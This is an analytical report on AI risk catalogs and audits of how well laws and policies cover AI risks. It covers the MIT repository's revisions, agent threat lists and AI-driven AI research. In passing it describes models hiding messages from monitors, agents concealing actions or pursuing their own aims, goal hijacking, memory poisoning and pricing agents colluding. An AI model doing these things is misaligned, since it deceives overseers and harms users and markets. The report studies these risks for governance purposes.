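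The results almost reverse for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. "Alignment & Control" had the highest average (1.04) of Franklin's eight groups. In the federal study, only 38 of 684 documents mention AI systems pursuing their own goals, and five of the 24 rows have fewer mentions.

The choice of documents probably explains much of this reversal. Franklin included company policies, and Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, against 1.3 for the AI Act. The same policy averaged 0.3 on economic risks. Franklin argues that companies already test their models for alignment problems, whereas governments would need new institutions to deal with job losses. This is close to what Hung and colleagues suggest about officials and established categories, since in both accounts people write rules about the risks they already have tools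 for.

### Comparing the two lists row by row

Some of the disagreement comes from Franklin and the MIT group dividing the subject into different rows. The table pairs several dangers with the nearest row in each list, so the pairings are approximate.

| Danger | MIT row and federal result | Franklin's row and result |
|---|---|---|
| A system behaves well in tests while pursuing other aims | No row of its own; nearest is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", 38 mentions, 10 with good coverage | "Deceptive alignment monitoring", near zero |
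| People lose abilities by relying on AI | "Loss of human agency and autonomy", 64 mentions, 16 with good coverage | "Capability atrophy safeguards", near zero |
| AI disrupts the economy as a whole | No row of its own; nearest is "Increased inequality and decline in employment quality", 36 mentions, 7 with good coverage | "Macroprudential AI regulation", near zero |
| Countries fail to coordinate in an AI emergency | No row of its own; nearest is "Governance failure", 267 mentions, 107 with good coverage | "Crisis coordination mechanisms", near zero |
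| A few companies gain too much power | "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", 21 mentions, 1 with good coverage | Within "Governance & Institutional", a group that averages 0.85 |
| AI agents collude or pass errors to one another | "Multi-agent risks", 9 mentions, 1 with good coverage | No row that fits |

Emergency coordination is the starkest case of a broad category hiding a gap. In the federal study, governance failure is one of the best-covered categories, in both breadth and depth. Its total of 107 documents with good coverage would be the same even if none of them had a plan for an AI emergency that crosses borders. Franklin made coordination in such emergencies a separate category and found almost no coverage of it.

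The table contains an example in the other direction. Hung and colleagues give concentrated power its own row, where the neglect is obvious. Franklin put the concentration of AI companies in a group with the second-highest average of the eight, so someone who read only the group averages would see no particular gap there.

An audit's results also depend on how its rows are worded. MIT's subdomains name hazards, while several of Franklin's rows name remedies, such as monitoring, safeguards or protocols. A law could discuss deceptive AI systems at length, require some protection other than monitoring, and still score poorly on "deceptive alignment monitoring" if that row is read strictly. Rows that name a remedy are harder to satisfy and so will tend to produce more gaps, but lawmakers can see from them what is missing.

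None of these findings comes from a controlled test of how the risk list affects the results, which would require scoring the same documents twice with the same method and changing only the list.

### Two lists for one archive

AGORA, whose staff tag documents with their own codes, provides the closest thing to such a test. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) uses those codes to study 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. This set should overlap heavily with the documents Hung and colleagues used, although it leaves out proposals.

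Security was again the most common risk, and reliability, which resembles MIT's robustness row, came second. The two lists therefore produced similar results for the most familiar risks. Security may have ranked first because most of these laws are sections of the annual defence authorisation acts.

The third most common risk was "safety". The Emerging Technology Observatory defines this tag as possible harm to human life, health, property or the environment, and its examples range from biological attacks to military systems that must work without satellite navigation. In the MIT list, environmental harm has its own row, with 38 mentions and two documents with good coverage. Under the safety tag, a law about environmental damage would add to the total for one of the best-covered risks, and readers couldn't tell from that total how rare such laws are.

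AGORA's risk tags also describe characteristics of AI systems, such as bias or transparency. The Observatory's analysts adapted them from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Collusion is hard to place under these tags because two pricing agents could each be secure, reliable and transparent and still settle on a high price together. An auditor who had only these tags might have no obvious way to record what was distinctive about a law against such collusion.

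### What the audits do well

Once a catalog lists a risk, auditors can quickly find out whether documents neglect it. The MIT catalog launched without an entry for multi-agent risks, but by October 2025, little more than a year later, CSET and the MIT group had named them among the three least covered subdomains. For comparison, Hung and colleagues found that one provision in their collection took 664 days to go from proposal to enactment.

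Auditors can also repeat their work to see whether coverage has changed. After the update that CSET announced in April 2026, the same three subdomains remained among the least covered. A lawmaker who drafted a bill on interacting agents could check the next version to see whether others had done the same. Readers can easily challenge the scores in Franklin's grid because it includes the excerpts and reasoning behind them.

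*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a website that groups catalogued risks, incidents and governance documents under the same 24 subdomains. A user can pick a subdomain and see whether it has many incidents but few rules. Michaels and colleagues restrict these comparisons, partly because each incident gets only one domain even when it belongs in several.

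This convenience makes a missing row a bigger problem, because a danger without a row has no page in any of the linked collections. Readers who already suspect an unlisted danger can search all the collections on the website by keyword and meaning, but those who only browse the subdomains will probably never come across it.

### What a low score leaves open

Hung and colleagues write that their findings "do not necessarily indicate that the identified sectors or risks are inadequately governed". Finance, for example, has the widest gap of any sector between expert-rated vulnerability and the share of documents that mention it, but it is heavily regulated, and AGORA excludes most of the general financial rules that might apply to AI. National security documents may be missing because some are secret.

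They are equally cautious about high scores, because a document with detailed procedures may not work in practice and a proposed bill counts as much as a law in force. A risk could therefore score high without any effective rule addressing it.

These warnings all concern risks that have a row in the audit's catalog. Franklin's essay shows what happens to a risk that has none. Franklin noticed that autonomous AI agents did not fit cleanly into any of the 29 subcategories, and judged that no existing instrument dealt with them coherently. That may well be right, but the judgment came from Franklin's own knowledge of the subject rather than the scoring, and the grid has no score for agents in general that others could check. Hung and colleagues had a row for interacting agents, so they could score that part of the problem, and anyone can check the score again next year.

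## How new risks enter catalogs, and how often catalogs are revised

In April 2025, the MIT group added a row for multi-agent risks, the only row it has added since the repository opened. The row's dates are fairly well documented, so it is a good case for working out how long a new risk takes to reach an audit and how long each stage takes.

### From a first sign to an audit

A new risk usually goes through five stages. Somebody notices a first sign, such as an accident or a surprising experimental result. A researcher writes a paper about it. Someone surveying AI risks includes it in a framework. Catalog makers find that framework and copy the risk into their list. Then an auditor scores documents against the list.

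Different people do the work at each stage, and nobody is responsible for making sure the next stage happens. A researcher who describes a new risk usually stops once the paper is published. The risk gets into a broader framework only if someone else decides to write one.

An early sign of multi-agent risks was a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, which showed that advanced language models could hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text without equally capable monitoring systems noticing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published in February 2025, covered the subject as a whole. Slattery and colleagues drew on that report for the catalog's new row on multi-agent risks. The first audit results for the row came out in October 2025, about eight months after the report and six months after the catalog gained the row.

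### What the MIT repository admits

The repository's admission rules explain much of the delay before new risks enter it. A document must propose its own structured list of risks, so Slattery and colleagues leave out those that only discuss other people's classifications. They also leave out papers on a single category of risk, commentaries, theses, non-English work, and documents about one sector, one country or one very specific tool, such as the image generator DALL-E.

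New risks often appear first in literature about a single sector. If doctors notice that a diagnostic system fails in an unfamiliar way, they will probably describe it in a medical journal, as a problem with medical AI. The repository can't take the risk from that article. Someone else has to recognise that the same failure could happen in other sectors and include it in a general framework.

Slattery and colleagues added the rule against single-category documents after registering their protocol, to keep only the most relevant documents. That was reasonable, since a catalog that admitted every paper on every AI risk would need a far larger staff. The rule also means that at least one other person has usually thought a danger worth listing, although Slattery and colleagues say that inclusion is not endorsement.

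Their search also limited which documents could be included. On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven servers that host preprints. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to mention AI, a word such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". This produced 17,288 articles. Software ranked them by likely relevance, and two reviewers worked down the ranking until relevant papers stopped appearing. They screened 7,945 articles, read 91 in full, and accepted 43 documents, including those found by other routes.

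The reviewers tested the software's ranking with four key papers they already knew they wanted. It placed one of them several thousand positions below the point where they would have stopped. When they switched to another ranking model, that paper appeared within the first two records. They could catch the mistake only because they knew the paper existed, and an unfamiliar paper in the same position would have been left out without anyone realising.

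The database search found 21 of the 43 documents in the first version. Another 13 came from following citations, and experts suggested the remaining 9. More than half of the documents were therefore found through links to work that people already knew, so a rarely cited paper on a new subject is at a disadvantage.

### How documents have come in since 2024

Documents added to the repository since the original search have come from recommendations. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), anyone can suggest a document through a public form or by email. The team also asks experts at events, and the writers of newly accepted documents, what else it should read. Slattery and colleagues screen the suggestions about every three months. At least one reviewer decides whether a document qualifies. One author then copies out its risks and assigns each to a subdomain, and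 the core team discusses any that are hard to place.

The team received 44 recommendations between May 2024 and March 2025 and accepted 22. Slattery and colleagues report that it received 78 between March and December 2025 and accepted 9. The acceptance rate fell from 50% to about 12%. The reviewers may have become stricter, but the best-known general surveys were already in the repository by then, so people may have been sending in narrower papers.

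The team keeps a public record of the documents it has accepted and rejected. The rejected documents could be more useful to someone looking for uncatalogued risks, because a paper rejected for covering only one risk may be the first good description of that risk.

One weakness of relying on recommendations is that the people who send them must know about the repository, and many will work in the same field as its makers. Asking accepted authors for more suggestions will tend to bring in work similar to theirs. A nurse or trade union official who has seen something new go wrong is much less likely to fill in the form.

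### Four versions and a missed schedule

The repository has gone through four versions:

| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Total frameworks | Risk entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 56 | over 1,000 | 23 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

At the end of 2024, the MIT AI Risk Initiative said it intended to publish an update in each quarter of 2025. It published two, in April and December. It did better on its stretch goal of a major update that might add or remove categories, since the April version added the multi-agent row.

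No fifth version seems to have followed. In August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's list of resources and announcements had nothing newer than the December 2025 version, and the March 2026 journal article describes the same 74 frameworks. The group has also been building a governance map, an incident tracker and a database of safeguards, which may have left less time for a new version.

Dating a risk's entry into a catalog from update announcements takes some care. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that about 200 risk categories were added in December 2025, but the total rose by only 113, from 1,612 to 1,725. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, says the April 2025 update added 22 new frameworks, but that figure covers all additions since August 2024, including 13 made in December 2024.

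The last column of the table matters most for audits. Between the first version and the fourth, the repository gained 948 entries but only one row. Coders add a row when they find risks that don't fit any existing row, and they can place most new entries in the rows they already have. An update can therefore double the size of the database without changing what an auditor looks for.

For example, in December 2024 the group added a paper by Coghlan and Parker on how AI could harm nonhuman animals, deliberately and by accident. Slattery and colleagues put its risks under "Environmental harm", a row defined mainly by energy use, materials and carbon emissions. Anyone can now find harm to animals in the database, but an auditor who works by subdomain would credit a law on data centers' electricity use in the same row, and could not report that no law mentions animals.

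### How long the wait has been

The group's announcements make it possible to measure the delay for particular documents. For documents that became public before the repository opened in August 2024, the last column counts only the time since it opened, because the repository's makers can hardly be held responsible for the earlier delay.

| Document | Public by | Added | Delay | Delay since the repository opened |
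|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Safety Literature Review* | May 2018 | December 2024 | over 6 years | 4 months |
| UK government, *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* | November 2023 | December 2025 | 25 months | 16 months |
| Tang and colleagues, *Risks of AI Scientists* | 2024 | December 2025 | 11 to 23 months | 11 to 16 months |
| AIR 2024 | June 2024 | December 2024 | 6 months | 4 months |
| China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* | September 2024 | December 2024 | 4 months | 4 months |
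| Hammond and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | February 2025 | April 2025 | 2 months | 2 months |

The multi-agent report entered the catalog quickly, partly because of its timing. Hammond and colleagues released it on 19 February 2025, while Slattery and colleagues were still accepting recommendations for the version they published on 10 April. If the report had come out in May, it would not have been added until December.

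The reviewers also seem to have applied their rules flexibly. All the risks they took from the report fell under the single new row, so a strict reading of the ban on single-category documents would have excluded it. Presumably they admitted it because it divides multi-agent risks into several distinct kinds. The paper on animals is similarly narrow. So a first paper on a new danger has some chance of getting in, provided its author breaks the danger down into a structured list.

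The MIT search missed the UK government paper, which officials wrote for the AI safety summit of November 2023, five months before the search. The search covered Scopus and preprint servers, where governments don't usually publish. After that, the paper could enter the repository only if someone recommended it. In December 2024 the group added *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which the government had published as an annex to the same paper, but the main document was not added until a year later. That order probably reflects who happened to recommend what, rather than the importance of the two texts.

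Tang and colleagues wrote about AI systems that plan and run scientific experiments. The announcement doesn't give a reason for the delay. A reviewer could have hesitated over such a narrow subject, or nobody may have suggested the paper earlier.

These figures need two corrections before they can count as catalog delays, which run from the first public description of a risk to its entry. One correction makes the long delays less serious, because when a document was added late, other frameworks may already have contained the same risks. That is probably true of much of the UK paper, which was a general survey. Neither it nor the paper by Tang and colleagues led to a new row.

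The other correction makes the multi-agent delay longer than two months, because Hammond and colleagues were not the first to describe these risks. Economists were writing about price collusion between algorithms in the 2010s. In 2024 Anwar and colleagues included multi-agent safety failures in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, but the repository did not add that paper until December 2025, after it had created the row. Measured from the first description, the delay was certainly more than three months and arguably several years. The two-month figure measures only how quickly the catalog's makers acted once they were given a suitable document.

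### How other lists are revised

Other organizations revise their lists differently. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centers for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP, a volunteer group that works on software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on large language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes profiles, which apply its general AI risk framework to a particular technology or use.

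| List | Who can propose an entry | What prompts a revision | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Anyone, by recommending a document | Accepted frameworks that the team has coded | Four versions in 16 months, then a long gap |
| MITRE ATLAS | Outside contributors as well as staff | Real attacks, or demonstrations by security researchers | Numbered releases, several in some years |
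| OWASP top ten for language models | Volunteers in the project, who debate and vote | A decision to prepare a new edition | 15 months between the main editions of August 2023 and November 2024 |
| NIST generative AI profile | NIST drafts it and the public comments | An executive order of October 2023 | 9 months from the order to publication |

MITRE can add an entry after one well-documented attack, without waiting for a general survey. This suits security, where researchers can demonstrate attacks quickly, but it would work badly for slower or more speculative harms. Nobody can demonstrate power gradually concentrating in a few companies, for example, so a catalog that required a demonstration would list that risk only after the damage was visible.

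OWASP's list always has ten entries, so its volunteers can't add a risk without merging or dropping another. The November 2024 edition added an entry on the leaking of system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. Model theft, which had its own entry in 2023, became part of a broader one on excessive use of a system's resources. Companies still worried about theft, but someone who checked a company's policy against the headings of both editions could report a gap on theft with the 2023 list and would have no heading for it in the 2024 list.

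NIST was fast because the executive order set a deadline of 270 days. Governments can also get risks removed from a catalog. In July 2025 the White House recommended in *America's AI Action Plan* that NIST delete references to misinformation from its AI risk framework. If a catalog's makers delete a risk for political reasons, auditors who use the new edition will stop reporting gaps in the laws that cover it, even if those laws have not improved.

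These lists also draw on one another. The MIT group added NIST's generative AI profile to its repository in December 2024, about five months after NIST published it. A risk that entered the MIT repository this way appeared there only after NIST had finished its document and MIT had coded it.

### How much faster revision would help

If acceptable documents arrive at a steady rate, each waits on average for half the time between two versions. That is a month and a half with quarterly updates and six months with yearly ones. Keeping to a quarterly schedule would therefore shorten the average wait by about four and a half months, which matters when AI systems change noticeably within that time.

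Publishing new versions more often would not have helped the slowest documents much. Slattery and colleagues accepted nine recommendations between March and December 2025, and they added nine frameworks in December. So it probably took at least 16 months for someone to recommend the UK paper successfully, and at most nine more for the next version to come out. Repeating the April 2024 search every year, with government websites included, would probably have saved more time.

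Staff time limits both remedies because one person does the extraction and coding for each update. A language model could do much of the first reading, as one already does for governance documents. A person could then check the risks that the model cannot place, which are the ones that might need a new row.

The makers could also keep a provisional list of risks that a good paper supports but that have not yet appeared in any general framework. Auditors could score documents on these risks and report the results separately. Some entries would turn out to be duplicates or fads, which is a reason to keep them off the main list. But risks don't need wide support to enter the main list either. When the multi-agent row first appeared, only 3 of the 65 documents had any risks in it.

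None of these changes would help a catalog's makers discover new risks, because the makers revise it by copying what other people have described. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed risks that their sources missed.

### Comparing audits that used different versions

Revising a catalog also makes audits harder to compare over time. If the catalog's makers add three rows that the laws in the earlier example do not address, the country's score drops from 18 out of 24 (75%) to 18 out of 27 (67%), even though its laws have not changed.

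The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the country passes new laws that cover two of the old gaps and one of the three new rows. Its score is now 21 out of 27, or 78%, so a reader who compares this with the original 75% will see an improvement of only three points. The fair comparisons show much more progress:

| | Before the new laws | After the new laws | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 24 rows | 18 of 24 (75%) | 20 of 24 (83%) | +8 points |
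| All 27 rows | 18 of 27 (67%) | 21 of 27 (78%) | +11 points |
| Misleading comparison of old list with new | 18 of 24 (75%) | 21 of 27 (78%) | +3 points |

The easiest protection is to label the catalog version. If an auditor writes "75% of the 24 subdomains in the December 2025 version", readers can at least see that a later figure used a different list, though the label doesn't make the two figures comparable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives similar advice in a guide for AI assistants that answer questions about its data. It asks them to note the dataset's date when they discuss how well governance documents cover a risk.

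When a catalog gains new rows, someone has to score the old documents on them. Adding three rows to the federal study of 684 documents would take 684 × 3 = 2,052 new scores, on top of the existing 16,416. This costs little with a language model. But if the new rows change what belongs in the old ones, the auditor must redo all 684 × 27 = 18,468 scores. The auditor should also use the same model and instructions throughout, because changing either could change the scores.

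Suppose a 2021 law is re-scored against a revised catalog and gets "no mention" for a risk first added in 2025. The score shows a gap that a policymaker needs to know about when deciding whether to amend the law. It is poor evidence that the 2021 lawmakers were negligent, since they may have had no way of knowing about the risk.

The database behind the catalog has the same problem. All three documents with entries in the multi-agent row in April 2025 first appeared in that same update. The 56 earlier documents may contain nothing on the subject, or the coders may have left older entries in their original rows. If the coders left them there, the number of entries in the new row would understate how much earlier authors had written about interacting agents.

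The main argument for keeping categories stable is that every change creates work for the people who use them. Companies have built controls around the 24 subdomains, and the MIT group uses the same subdomains to sort incidents and laws. A catalog that changed its categories each quarter might be more up to date but less useful, because nobody could follow a trend for longer than three months.

How a catalog's makers revise it matters as much as how often they do. The MIT group added multi-agent risks at the end of the last domain, as number 7.6, so every other row kept its number and its old scores. Splitting a row is much more disruptive. If the group divided "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" into eight rows, an auditor could not tell from an old score which of the eight a law had covered, and would have to read the law again. Listing the narrower rows beneath the broad one avoids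 this, because an auditor can report the old total alongside the new detail.

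## Agents and AI-driven AI research in the catalogs

Since the MIT repository opened in August 2024, AI agents have become ordinary commercial products, and developers increasingly use AI systems to help build new AI systems. Security specialists published several lists of agent risks within little more than a year of the first big agent products. But AI-driven AI research still has no row of its own in the MIT repository, even though some of the companies doing it have tracked it as a separate danger since 2024.

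### How agents spread

Hobbyists were running agents in the spring of 2023, when an open-source program called AutoGPT let a language model set itself tasks and carry them out. It was unreliable, and few businesses depended on it. The large developers released agents later. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, and in January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also date the change to late 2024, and estimate that agents took about eighteen months to become an established way of using AI.

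OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, came out in January 2026. People used it to create more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours, according to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026).

Three general frameworks that many organisations follow had no category for agents. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, dates from December 2023. NIST published its generative AI profile in July 2024, and the EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

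That absence matters most for NIST's profile, which lists twelve risk areas, including false output, data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property. An auditor who used those twelve as rows would have nowhere to record a gap on agents. ISO/IEC 42001 instead requires an organisation to have procedures, such as an impact assessment, and a company that deploys an agent has to assess it like any other AI system. The standard doesn't list other kinds of risk either, so it's no surprise that it doesn't mention agents.

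One general list, OWASP's August 2023 top ten for language models, included an entry called "excessive agency" more than a year before the large developers released agents that could use a computer. The entry covered systems with more permissions or independence than their task needs.

### The lists written for agents

OWASP's volunteers went on to write a separate taxonomy of threats to agents, which they published in February 2025 and describe as the first of its kind. In December they followed it with a ranked list. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, give its ten entries, which in plainer words are:

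1. An attacker hijacks the agent's goal.
2. The agent misuses a legitimate tool.
3. The agent acts with stolen or excessive permissions.
4. A component that the agent loads, such as a plugin, is malicious.
5. The agent runs code that nobody expected it to run.
6. An attacker plants false information in the agent's memory.
7. Forged messages between agents misdirect them.
8. One error cascades through a chain of automated systems.
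9. The agent's confident explanations persuade a person to approve something harmful.
10. The agent conceals what it is doing or acts on aims of its own.

Only the seventh and eighth entries clearly belong in the multi-agent row that the MIT group added in April 2025. The others can all happen with a single agent, and an auditor using the MIT catalog would have to spread them over several older rows. Goal hijacking would probably go under system security, misplaced trust under overreliance, and concealment under AI pursuing its own goals. The catalog has no obvious row for a law that limits what a single agent may access or do without permission, so different scorers could credit such a law under any of these rows or under none.

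Other organisations were working on the same subject. On 24 April 2025, Microsoft's security testers released a taxonomy of how agents fail, announced in the company's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, adapted NIST's general risk framework to agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wrote AIUC-1, a set of controls for agents, and bases a certificate on it.

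| Date | Publication | What it contributed on agents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | OWASP top ten for language models | One entry, "excessive agency" |
| February 2025 | OWASP agent threat taxonomy | A full list of threats to agents |
| April 2025 | Microsoft taxonomy, first version | Security and safety failures of agents |
| 2025 | AIUC-1 | Controls for certifying agents |
| 2025 | Cloud Security Alliance profile | Levels of autonomy, tool use, and who answers for delegated tasks |
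| December 2025 | OWASP top ten for agents | Ten ranked risks |
| June 2026 | Microsoft taxonomy, second version | Seven more kinds of failure |

A catalog can omit a risk that its makers know about. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), IBM's general catalog of AI risks, had four categories when IBM released it in March 2025, none of them for agents. IBM also published a white paper on the opportunities and risks of agents that month; its German edition is *KI-Agenten* (2025). Anyone who audited a policy against the atlas that spring would have missed agents. IBM has since added an agent category to the atlas, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues list the new category in their July 2026 paper.

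Specialist lists fall behind too. The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy had no dedicated entry for attacks on what an agent sees on a screen, such as text too small for a person to notice. Microsoft added one in June 2026, more than 19 months after Anthropic released its computer-using model. That interval starts at a product's release, so it isn't strictly a catalog delay. But the people writing the taxonomy worked on agents full-time, and a general catalog is unlikely to be faster.

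### The Eticas crosswalk

Galdon Clavell and colleagues tried to measure how well existing frameworks cover agents. They work for Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, and they compared eight public categories of its taxonomy with 18 outside frameworks. For each pair they recorded a close match, a weaker match or no match. These are their results for "Agentic AI":

| Match | Number | Frameworks |
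|---|---|---|
| Close | 5 | AIUC-1, the Cloud Security Alliance profile, OWASP's top ten for agents, IBM's atlas, AIR 2024 |
| Weaker | 2 | EU AI Act, NIST's general risk framework |
| None | 11 | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's generative AI profile, the MIT repository and eight others |

They conclude that only IBM's atlas and the three frameworks written for agents cover the subject directly, and that all four date from 2025 or later. They call this a structural gap, because regulators and standards bodies take years to negotiate a text, while agents spread much faster.

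The broad pattern is believable, since NIST's twelve risk areas do not include agents. But the paper concludes that direct coverage is recent and confined to specialist lists and IBM, which leaves out AIR 2024, a general catalog from June 2024 that the paper's own table lists as a close match. If that match is right, direct coverage is broader and began earlier than the paper claims.

The MIT repository's score is also hard to accept. Half of the Eticas category is about interactions between agents, including coordination failures and cascading errors, and the MIT row on multi-agent risks describes almost exactly the same thing. Yet the table doesn't show even a weak match between the category and MIT's repository. It also shows no match between MIT and the Eticas category "Governance", although MIT has a row called "Governance failure". The most likely explanation is that the Eticas team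 has not finished comparing its taxonomy with MIT's. The team did the comparison by hand and describes all its matches as tentative.

Environmental impact has four close matches, fewer than the five for agents, and it has no match with the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 or any of the other laws and certifiable standards. Galdon Clavell and colleagues nonetheless describe environmental coverage as strong but narrow, and agent coverage as the starkest gap.

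The paper discloses that Eticas sells AI audits. Eticas benefits from a finding that the main legal frameworks are incomplete for agents, because its own taxonomy has an agent category, which the paper presents as a contribution. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the comparison, preferably with two people scoring each pair separately, but it doesn't make the finding wrong.

Eticas first added agents as an "emerging" category for internal use, with seven subcategories, and published it only after matching it to other frameworks and trying it out. Of the company's 70 current subcategories, 38 are still emerging and unpublished. These are close to the provisional list that the MIT group could keep, except that outsiders can't see them. An auditor looking for risks that have not yet reached the main catalogs would probably find those 38 more interesting than the 32 that Eticas has published.

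### Do general rules need to name agents?

A law can apply to agents without mentioning them. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that EU lawmakers deliberately left the term out of the AI Act to avoid revising their definitions whenever AI designs changed. The Act regulates any "AI system", and agents fit every part of its definition, which is roughly a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings.

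Under the EU AI Act, the legal duties that apply to an agent depend on what it does. If an agent screens job applications, the Act treats it as high-risk, and its provider must meet the full set of requirements for such systems, including risk management and human oversight. If it answers customers' questions and issues refunds, the Act mainly requires the company to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Developers of the most powerful underlying models have further duties, regardless of what anyone builds on them.

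Nannini and colleagues conclude that, under these general duties, a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts over time in ways that its provider can't trace. The Act may therefore bar some agents from high-risk uses, yet an auditor who searched it for the word "agent" would record agents as a gap.

This is a good but partial reply to the Eticas finding. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had published no guidance on agents, and its help desk described its thinking as preliminary. The technical standards that will spell out the AI Act's requirements are also behind schedule. Nannini and colleagues note that OWASP's work on agents came too late for the drafting of the cybersecurity standard, whose working documents did not yet reflect it. Even after a risk enters a catalog, there can therefore be a second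 delay before it reaches the standards that companies follow.

Duties on individual systems are also poorly suited to addressing collusion. If two retailers' pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, each provider can show that its own system is properly documented and supervised, but neither provider controls how the agents interact. An auditor who concludes that the AI Act covers agents in general would be wrong to assume that it covers such collusion.

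The EU has since come a little closer to naming agents. On 8 July 2026, its legislators adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, due to enter into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The amendments added *Annex XIV*, a list of codes that show which types of high-risk AI system an organisation is competent to assess. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the annex gives agentic AI as an example under the code for emerging technologies that no other code covers.

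The amended Act adds agents to EU law in an "other" row. This gives the authorities a useful way to ask whether an assessor understands agents, but it creates no new duty for anyone who builds or uses one. An auditor who scored the amended Act for any mention of agents would record an improvement, even though the rules for agents have not changed.

Auditors should record separately whether a law names agents and whether its general duties apply to them. The second question requires legal judgment and is much harder to delegate to a language model, which may be why auditors mostly answer the first.

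### How AI could speed up its own development

The idea that machines might speed up their own development is much older than any risk catalog. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that this might quickly leave human intelligence far behind. The modern concern also applies to less capable systems. If AI systems make researchers faster, the next system arrives sooner and speeds up research further. Safety testing, regulation and public debate still take as long as before, so each new system gets less scrutiny than the last. People may also stop understanding how new systems work in detail, which would make it easier for a flaw in one generation to carry over to the next.

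How fast such a loop would run is uncertain. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments take computing power and time. If those are the bottleneck, even a large supply of AI researchers would speed up research only modestly.

The speed also depends on which parts of the work AI systems can do. A system could take over much of a laboratory's routine work, such as writing code and running planned experiments, and still be poor at inventing new methods.

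### Two words in a broad row

Slattery and colleagues list "AI development" among the abilities in their row on dangerous capabilities, along with weapons and persuasion. Toby Shevlane and colleagues had already included it in a very similar list in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023.

The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act shows what can happen when all these abilities share one score. US senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced the bill in July 2023. It addresses only biological and chemical dangers. It would have the federal health department's preparedness office assess whether people could use AI to develop new pathogens, bioweapons or chemical weapons, and act on the threat.

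On the three-point scale that Hung and colleagues use, the bill earns at least a 2 for dangerous capabilities, because weapons development is one of them. A generous scorer might regard the assessment as an explicit measure with a clear procedure and give it a 3. If the catalog listed the capabilities separately beneath the main row, the result would look like this:

| Line in the audit | Score for the bill |
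|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities (whole row) | 2 or 3 |
| — Weapons development | 2 or 3 |
| — Persuasion and manipulation | 1 (no mention) |
| — Cyber-offence | 1 (no mention) |
| — AI development | 1 (no mention) |

The bill also gets credit in a different row, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", which covers people using AI to make weapons. Slattery and colleagues state that their domains are not mutually exclusive, and Hung and colleagues scored every document on every row, so a careful scorer who follows those rules will count the same few lines about pathogens twice. One could argue that the bill belongs only in the weapons row, where the credit would not hide anything about AI research.

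There is a reasonable case against giving AI-driven AI research its own row. It could make other harms arrive sooner, but it isn't itself a harm in the way that fraud or discrimination is, and a catalog with a row for everything that might speed up AI would soon be unmanageable. Galdon Clavell and colleagues make a related complaint that catalogs in general mix up harms, the ways they come about, and their underlying causes.

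However, the MIT catalog already has rows of this kind, such as "Competitive dynamics". AI-driven AI research also needs its own safeguards. Screening orders for dangerous DNA helps against bioweapons but does nothing about a company whose models are designing their successors. Regulators would need to know how developers use their models internally and how quickly their research is speeding up to address that risk.

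### What the companies were already tracking

The strongest evidence that specialists were ahead of the catalogs comes from AI companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that have published frontier safety frameworks, policies on how they find and limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Three of the largest developers gave AI-driven AI research a heading of its own in these policies:

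| Company | First separate entry | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | A model could speed up the pace of progress in AI algorithms threefold |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | In a March 2025 revision, a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A model helps every researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would |

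Google DeepMind's entry came three months before the MIT repository opened. By December 2026, more than two and a half years after that entry, the repository still had no row on the subject.

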